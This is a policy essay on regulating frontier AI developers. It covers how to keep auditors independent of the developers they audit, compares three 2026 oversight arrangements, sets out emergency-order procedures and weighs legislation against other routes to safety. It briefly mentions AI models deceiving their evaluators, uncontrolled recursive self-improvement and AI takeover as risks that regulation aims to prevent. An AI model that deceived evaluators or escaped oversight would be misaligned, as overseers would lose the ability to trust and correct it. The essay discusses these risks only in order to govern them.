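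A developer would have to pass both thresholds, so a company that had spent $20 billion but not yet sold anything would escape both kinds of check. King wants Congress to close this gap by making either threshold sufficient. He also objects that officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation.

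King expects competition to improve verification, because no developer will want a verifier known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer notices immediately if a verifier is slow or expensive, and may not learn that the verifier missed a danger until after an accident. A verifier may also be slow because it is thorough. Without strong supervision, competition will therefore reward speed and low prices more reliably than it rewards finding dangers.

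### When the developer chooses the auditor

Bullock describes the likely result as a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A developer can start this without bribing anyone, by replacing an auditor that finds too many faults, because other auditors will notice.

Suppose an auditor expects to make $10 million in profit from a developer over the coming years. It finds a serious fault, and if it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the developer will replace it. Reporting the fault would therefore cost the auditor $5 million on average. Suppose also that the government rechecks one audit in ten, always finds a hidden fault, and revokes the licence of an auditor that hid one. If the auditor has no other clients and hides the fault, it has a 10% chance of losing the $10 million, which is a loss of $1 million on average. It therefore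 earns more on average by hiding the fault.

An auditor with many clients has more to lose if its licence is revoked. In this example, it would need at least six clients of the same size before it earned more by being honest, which would mean auditing all six companies that signed the September accord. Threatening to revoke licences may therefore work less well in AI than in accounting, where a large firm has thousands of clients.

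The government could recheck more than half the audits, which would deter even an auditor with one client from lying. It could also choose the auditor. Developers could then no longer punish an auditor for honesty by replacing it, and even occasional rechecks would deter lying.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a combination of these remedies. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

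Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of assigning auditors from the effect of rechecking their work.

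Rechecking a judgment about catastrophic AI risk is also harder than measuring smoke again. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult". An honest auditor with a poor test can still approve a dangerous model. But the Indian auditors had good instruments and still gave false results, so better tests for AI won't be enough if developers still control who runs them.

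American accounting law offers a less drastic remedy. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent board members, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay for their own audits, but their managers have less power over the auditor.

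### Three remedies compared

| | Illinois act | Great American AI Act draft | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The developer |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Independence from the AI industry, with disclosure of funding | Required but not defined |
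| Qualifications | Competence and experience, but no licence | A federal licence | None stated |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | That, and whether its safety measures are adequate | Whether its controls work |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months | No deadline for finishing |
| Penalty for a lenient auditor | None in the act | Loss of licence | None |

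The Illinois act deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest. It also requires the audit report to name the people who worked on it, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts, and the lead auditor must sign it. These requirements would make it easier to hold a careless auditor responsible. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer advice on designing its safety controls.

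Illinois officials would also find it hard to recheck an audit. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents, and the state may receive a redacted report. There are good security reasons for both rules, but an official who suspects that an auditor was too lenient could have little more evidence than the public does.

Bullock thinks a state lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing system for companies based elsewhere, so he doesn't blame the drafters of the Illinois act. The act gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed for company accounts. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The profession has until 2028 to develop, and some firms that test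 models or audit computer security could adapt, but few people know enough about both auditing and frontier models.

The Great American AI Act draft would have been stronger, because CAISI could have written rules for auditors and put a bad one out of business. But its requirement that developers have safety frameworks would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the first audits might not have started until the end of the first year. An auditor that expects its market to disappear two years later has less reason to invest in a good reputation. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the later FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward, but thinks oversight would start too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision.

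The September accord is the weakest of the three. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing, or leave the most dangerous risks out of the auditor's instructions. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and outside reviews of auditors' work.

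Schellman sells AI audits, so Desai has a commercial interest in rules that would send it more customers or exclude cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor with such an interest, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Their argument is still persuasive, because Bullock, who doesn't sell audits, reaches much the same conclusion and the Indian experiment supports it. Their interest matters more when they propose who should qualify as an auditor. A rule that favoured established accounting and security firms might exclude small research groups that are better at finding dangerous abilities.

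The most direct remedy would be to take the choice of auditor away from the developer, which none of the three arrangements does. CAISI could assign auditors from a list of licensed firms and pay them from a fee on developers, much as Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running its act. Assigned auditors might know less about a particular company's systems, and changing them often would let more people see its secrets. Appointing auditors for about three years, without letting the developer end the appointment early, would reduce both problems.

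Developers will probably resist. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to consider which parts of the process lawyers can keep confidential. A developer that fears lawsuits has another reason to prefer an auditor who writes little down. A statute could reduce that fear by lowering penalties for faults that developers fix promptly after an audit.

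### Does voluntary action lead to law or displace it?

If developers hire auditors voluntarily, legislators may find it easier to make audits compulsory, or may decide that a law is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the second possibility in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), where "preempt" means to forestall a law, not to override one. They ran survey experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for regulation.

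In experiments of this kind, researchers randomly choose some people to read that companies have adopted a voluntary programme to reduce pollution. They then compare how strongly these people and the rest support government regulation. Because the groups are chosen at random, a consistent difference between them is probably due to reading about the programme and not to earlier opinions.

Malhotra and colleagues found that fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter government rules among voters, officials and even activists, who might be expected to be the hardest to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A company can therefore benefit politically from a promise that costs it much less than the law it avoids.

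The experiments measured what people said about environmental rules shortly after reading a description. They didn't follow a bill through a legislature, where lobbyists and party leaders matter too, and people may react differently to a technology they fear could kill them. The September accord also lacked full participation, because Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer stayed out. A majority of Americans in both parties still wanted stricter rules the following month, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether more would have wanted them if the companies had promised nothing.

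Safety frameworks are an example of voluntary rules becoming law. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models by level of danger, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set similar thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't explain how, and the Code of Practice supplied the details, partly from what companies had already begun to do.

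SB 53 then made frameworks compulsory in California, and its wording spread to New York, Illinois and the Great American AI Act draft. The Illinois text still allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", which fits Anthropic's system of levels.

The most demanding Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, carried over less fully into the EU Code and SB 53. In the EU Code's version, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set itself. SB 53 has no equivalent. It requires a developer to describe how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but doesn't forbid releasing one that failed them.

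Voluntary frameworks may therefore have made a disclosure law easier to pass, because developers could hardly argue that they were unable to write documents they had already published. The frameworks may also have helped opponents resist a stricter law, because legislators could treat the industry's existing practice as a reasonable standard. We can't know whether California would have passed a stronger law in 2025, or none, without the frameworks.

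The September accord could also either lead to legislation or displace it. It suggests turning its steps into law over time, but Duball reported it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Legislators can make displacement less likely by treating voluntary rules as temporary from the start, as Britain did with embryo research. For example, a bill could make the accord's audits compulsory from a fixed date, with public rules on who may perform them. Companies could not then delay the law just by announcing more promises.

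### Emergency orders under a statute

The FRONTIER Act, as King describes it, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A statute that spelled out the procedure might work as follows:

1. **Finding.** The secretary states in writing that a particular model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, and that no milder measure would work in time.
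2. **Order.** The secretary chooses the narrowest measure that would work, such as blocking one ability, limiting access to certain users or pausing a training run.
3. **Notice.** Officials contact the developer before the order takes effect if they safely can, and otherwise at the same time. They announce publicly within a day that an order exists.
4. **Reasons.** Within two days, the developer receives the technical evidence, with secret material going only to staff or lawyers who have security clearance. The public receives a summary within a week.
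5. **Court review.** A federal judge hears the case within a week, with help from an independent technical expert. The government has to prove its case, and customers who have lost access can take part.
6. **Time limit.** The order ends after 14 days. The judge may extend it once, for another 14 days, if the danger continues. A longer restriction needs a vote in Congress or a full court case.

The exact periods are debatable, but other laws already contain similar protections. The FDA can order a company to recall dangerous food, and the company can have a hearing within two days. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

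Under this timetable, officials could still have imposed the export controls on 12 June 2026, but Anthropic would have received the evidence behind them by 14 June and a hearing by 19 June. The controls would have ended on 26 June unless a judge had extended them.

A president might try to avoid the time limit by issuing a new order whenever the old one expired. The statute should therefore forbid a second order based on the same facts. It should also stop officials from using export controls or other general powers to impose the same restriction without these protections. Otherwise, officials would have little reason to choose the procedure that involves a judge.

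Judges may defer too much to officials who warn of disaster, particularly when the evidence is secret. An independent expert would help, and so would making the government explain why less capable models don't pose the same danger. A judge who misunderstands the evidence might also lift the order on a dangerous model. The statute could reduce that risk by keeping the order in force for a few days while the government appeals.

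Even a well-designed order would come too late for a model whose weights were already public. The statute would have to let officials act before publication, so they would need to know what the model could do while its developer still had the only copy.

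## Should people who think AI is seriously risky put their effort into legislation?

Congress has not passed a law that would let officials stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights. Getting one passed would take lawyers, campaigners and money that people worried about AI could instead put into safety work inside a frontier developer, lobbying officials who already have some power over AI, or pressing for an agreement with China.

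The argument for working on legislation goes roughly like this:

1. One careless developer could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, so safety rules have to bind the least careful developer.
2. Only a law can bind every developer in a country, and keep binding them when a company changes its policy or a new president takes office.
3. Enforcing such a law takes officials who understand frontier models, and a government needs years to find and train them.
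4. Therefore, people who think AI is seriously risky should put their effort into legislation, and should start now.

### How good are the premises?

Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 11%. If five of them voluntarily cut their own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 3%, and the sixth company accounts for two thirds of what is left. So voluntary care by most of the industry would greatly reduce the risk, but a law would still have to deal with the last company.

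But the five careful companies may not stay careful as the sixth catches up. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. He was leaving to join METR, an outside evaluator.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that a law would bind, supports the second premise. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." "Only" is slightly too strong, because injured people can already sue any developer for carelessness. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doesn't think it is enough by itself. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that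 liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives.

A law also binds companies only to what its text requires. The three state laws apply to every large developer but let each one decide how much risk is acceptable. The second premise is therefore true of a strong law, but campaigners can't assume they will get one.

The third premise has good support. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the federal government keeps extending laws written for other industries to cover new technology, and that each extension makes the next one harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Khan, in a markup of OpenAI's proposal, points out that most of what such a regime would need, including ways to measure danger and institutions to assess it, doesn't exist yet.

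However, a government can build expertise without a full safety law, as Britain did with its institute. The third premise is therefore a reason to fund testers early, whichever bill passes.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is the most detailed proposal for legislation from the head of a frontier developer. It has five parts:

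1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
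5. The government could block the training or use of models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards.

The fourth part is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding what is happening.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative magazine National Review, that these ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies get the government to write rules in their favour. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses making many small custom models cannot.

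The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound. A $10 million audit takes 10% of revenue from a company with $100 million in sales, but only 0.01% from one with $100 billion. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies, but Sacks doubts that an exemption would last. In October he objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

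He has a point about that number. In May, Epoch AI counted about six times as many models above 10²⁵ operations as above the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws, and more models will pass 10²⁵ as computing gets cheaper. A second threshold based on revenue or spending would protect most start-ups, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

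Regulatory capture describes some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost small companies proportionally more. The waiting period would burden the leading developers most, including Anthropic, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. That is a reason to check who benefits from each clause, but a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

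Some people share Sacks's suspicion even though they fear AI far more than he does. The MisAnthropic Statement, published in November, accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its signatories include Nate Soares, who has argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks said that many safety groups privately agreed but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. If he is right, legislators hear less independent criticism of Anthropic's proposals than they should.

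A law like Amodei's would also give officials great power over an industry on which much of the economy depends. A government could use that power against a company it disliked, or to steer the technology towards its own ends. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is still so weak. He sees "many huge problems" with letting the government block models, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

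Officials already have power over AI developers, and in June they used export controls against Anthropic. This weakens the fear of state power as an argument against legislation, since a statute with proper safeguards could leave developers less exposed to officials' whims than they are today.

### Is there still time for a law?

Many people who accept all three premises still think legislation will come too late. In October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, estimates that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, will arrive in perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. On that timeline, a federal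 bill whose main duties began in mid-2029 would come far too late.

On these assumptions, Jurkovic recommends persuading the companies to slow down without government involvement. But he also recommends lobbying California for a law or an executive order, and lobbying Washington if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. So his argument counts against a slow federal bill much more than against legislation in general.

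In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) respond to people who have given up on government altogether. They concede that the prospects for a federal law look grim if only a few months remain, though they put the odds at "far from zero". The executive branch can move very fast, but they consider it too capricious to rely on. They think the states offer the best chance. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposed giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January.

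California is a sensible place to try legislation, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there. The state can also act quickly, since an urgent bill can take effect immediately if two thirds of each house vote for it. But an emergency shutdown power would face at least as much opposition as the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, so Hashim and colleagues may be too hopeful about how strong a Californian law would be.

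The journalist Kelsey Piper warns that anyone who gives up on laws and treaties is left with persuading the companies to slow down on their own, which she calls "a terrible plan". Her warning doesn't make a law more likely to arrive in time, but it is a fair reply to people who compare legislation with an ideal alternative instead of the one they would actually have.

The forecasts may also be wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if fully automated AI research is 2 to 10 years away. Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 50% chance each that it is one year or five years away. A three-year campaign for a law would be useless in the first case but might be decisive in the second. The campaign could still be the best use of her time if nothing she could do within a year would make much difference.

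Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Import AI 405* (2025) that he expected powerful AI within a few years, but worried about backing policies that would make sense only if he was right. Until then he had supported measures that were useful either way. Paying for government testers and requiring incident reports would be useful in both cases, while a ban on training large models would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out to be decades away.

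### Working inside the companies, or through officials

Amodei uses a theory he calls the "Race to the Top" to defend building frontier models at a safety-minded company. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This requires no legislation and can work within months.

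Mowshowitz finds the mechanism appealing but thinks it has a large downside. A company influences its rivals more when it leads, but leading also pushes them to build more powerful models sooner. Amodei acknowledges this tension, and also that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety practices that spread are worth the acceleration.

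Bengio goes further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at those companies. He grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. He invites them to join efforts such as LawZero, his non-profit developer of safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just promised more than $200 million. He is recruiting for his own organisation, though he has little to gain financially.

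Even senior insiders say they need outside help. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement whose signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If these people can't slow the race from inside, a junior safety researcher probably can't either. However, the statement does not ask for a statute. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

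People who work at AI companies can still make a law work better by inventing the tests it might require and by reporting a company that cheats. An expert in detecting deception by AI models might use little of that skill if she became a lobbyist. If many safety-minded staff left at once, the companies might also be slower to notice dangerous behaviour in their models. Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive for people whose work mainly helps to release models than for those whose findings could stop a release.

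Lobbying the executive can produce results even faster than working inside a company, but few people have the access to do it. Those who do may oppose the campaigner's aims, like the technology executives whose overnight campaign stopped the signing ceremony in May. Officials also have to want to act, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks called the fears about AI "a panic" in September. Lobbying the White House makes sense for a campaigner with a sympathetic contact there, but most people have a better chance of influencing a state legislator.

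### Could a weak law do more harm than having none?

When the draft Great American AI Act came out in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call. Campaigners could support such a bill as a first step or oppose it in the hope of a stronger one.

Suppose a strong law would remove 40% of the risk and has a 30% chance of passing, and a weak law would remove 10%. Holding out for the strong law removes 12% of the risk on average. If Congress instead passes the weak law, and this halves the chance of later getting the strong one to 15%, the average is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 10%, or 14.5%. Taking the weak law is better unless it cuts the chance of a strong one below about 7%.

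The answer changes if the weak law displaces state laws. Suppose that, without any federal law, the states' rules would remove 5% of the risk. Holding out would then remove an expected 15.5% of the risk (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%), making the weak law the worse choice. The United States passed strong laws on medicines after a weak one in 1906, but a weak AI law with broad preemption could stop the states from passing stronger ones.

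Campaigners will probably face this choice in 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes the need for any bill to survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules. In October he argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it preempts state law. Most safety campaigners want nearly the opposite on both points. According to Khan's markup, OpenAI's proposal specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring danger. A law written that way could remove state protections on its first day and take years to replace them.

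Anthropic's position on preemption has changed. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted "surgical" preemption, in which a federal law would override state law only on the safety functions it covered. By November, Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Bullock also wanted a federal law without the June draft's broad preemption. People who support legislation can reasonably oppose a particular bill over its preemption clause alone.

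### Developers in other countries

An American law can require foreign companies to meet safety standards before they sell in the United States, but it can't control what a laboratory in Beijing trains or publishes. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concludes that any practical plan to slow AI must include a policy on China. It describes two that safety advocates have proposed, which are to hold Chinese developers back, for example with chip controls, or to make a deal with China. Amodei supports a version of each, including an agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

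Lifland thinks Amodei relies too heavily on a domestic slowdown. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period from January 2027 would postpone fully automated AI research by a median of only about two months. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

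Others want a permanent international body. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports one such appeal from October. Bengio gives a discouraging precedent from 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

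A treaty would also have to get through Congress. The Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all 100 are present, compared with the 60 that most bills need. A president can make less formal agreements alone, but would still need legal power to make American developers comply. China would have little reason to trust an American promise to slow down if no American official could enforce it. Domestic legislation is therefore useful to people who want a treaty, even if they think it would achieve little by itself.

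### Comparing the routes with invented numbers

One way to compare two routes is to multiply four guesses for each: the chance that the government adopts a measure, the chance it arrives in time, the share of the risk it would remove, and the chance it lasts as long as needed. The result is the share of the total risk that the route removes on average. The numbers below are invented.

| | Adopted | In time | Share of risk removed | Lasts | Result |
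|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Executive action | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.076 |
| Legislation with better timing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.086 |

Under the initial estimates, executive action removes 7.6% of the risk and legislation removes 5.4%. Legislation removes more than executive action if its chance of arriving in time exceeds 0.7. Two people who agree about how laws work can therefore recommend different routes if one expects dangerous AI in a year and the other in five. Campaigning for a law to start earlier could also matter more than campaigning for slightly stricter duties.

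The estimates of executive action's chances of being adopted and of lasting are also doubtful. The 0.7 for adoption reflects how easily a president can sign an order, but it may be too high for an administration whose advisers call the fears a panic. At 0.5, executive action would also score 0.054. The 0.4 for lasting may be too low, because an order needs to last only as long as the danger does. If the critical period were 18 months and the president had two years left in office, the chance of lasting might be 0.8, and with adoption at 0.7 the score would double to 0.151.

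The four guesses also depend on one another. A law that removes more of the risk will attract more opposition, which lowers its chance of passing. The table cannot account for a measure that makes things worse, such as a weak law with broad preemption, or for the benefits and freedoms that people might lose under a strict law.

It also treats the two routes as separate, when each affects the other. Officials can gain experience from carrying out an executive order that helps them enforce a later statute, or legislators can decide that the order makes a statute unnecessary. Companies may keep their promises because they fear a bill, even if it never passes. Adding the two scores together would also be a mistake, because both measures might remove the same part of the risk.

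Finally, the table compares whole routes, but a campaigner needs to know what her own effort would add. Suppose $5 million would raise the chance of passing a law from 0.30 to 0.33, or the chance of an executive order from 0.70 to 0.71. Spending the money on the law, with its original timing, would remove 0.54% of the risk on average, while spending it on the order would remove about 0.11%. Legislation is therefore about five times as good a use of this money, even though executive action scores higher in the table. The figures would also be different for a former White House official who still has access to the president's staff, or for an engineer who could find a way to stop models from deceiving their evaluators.
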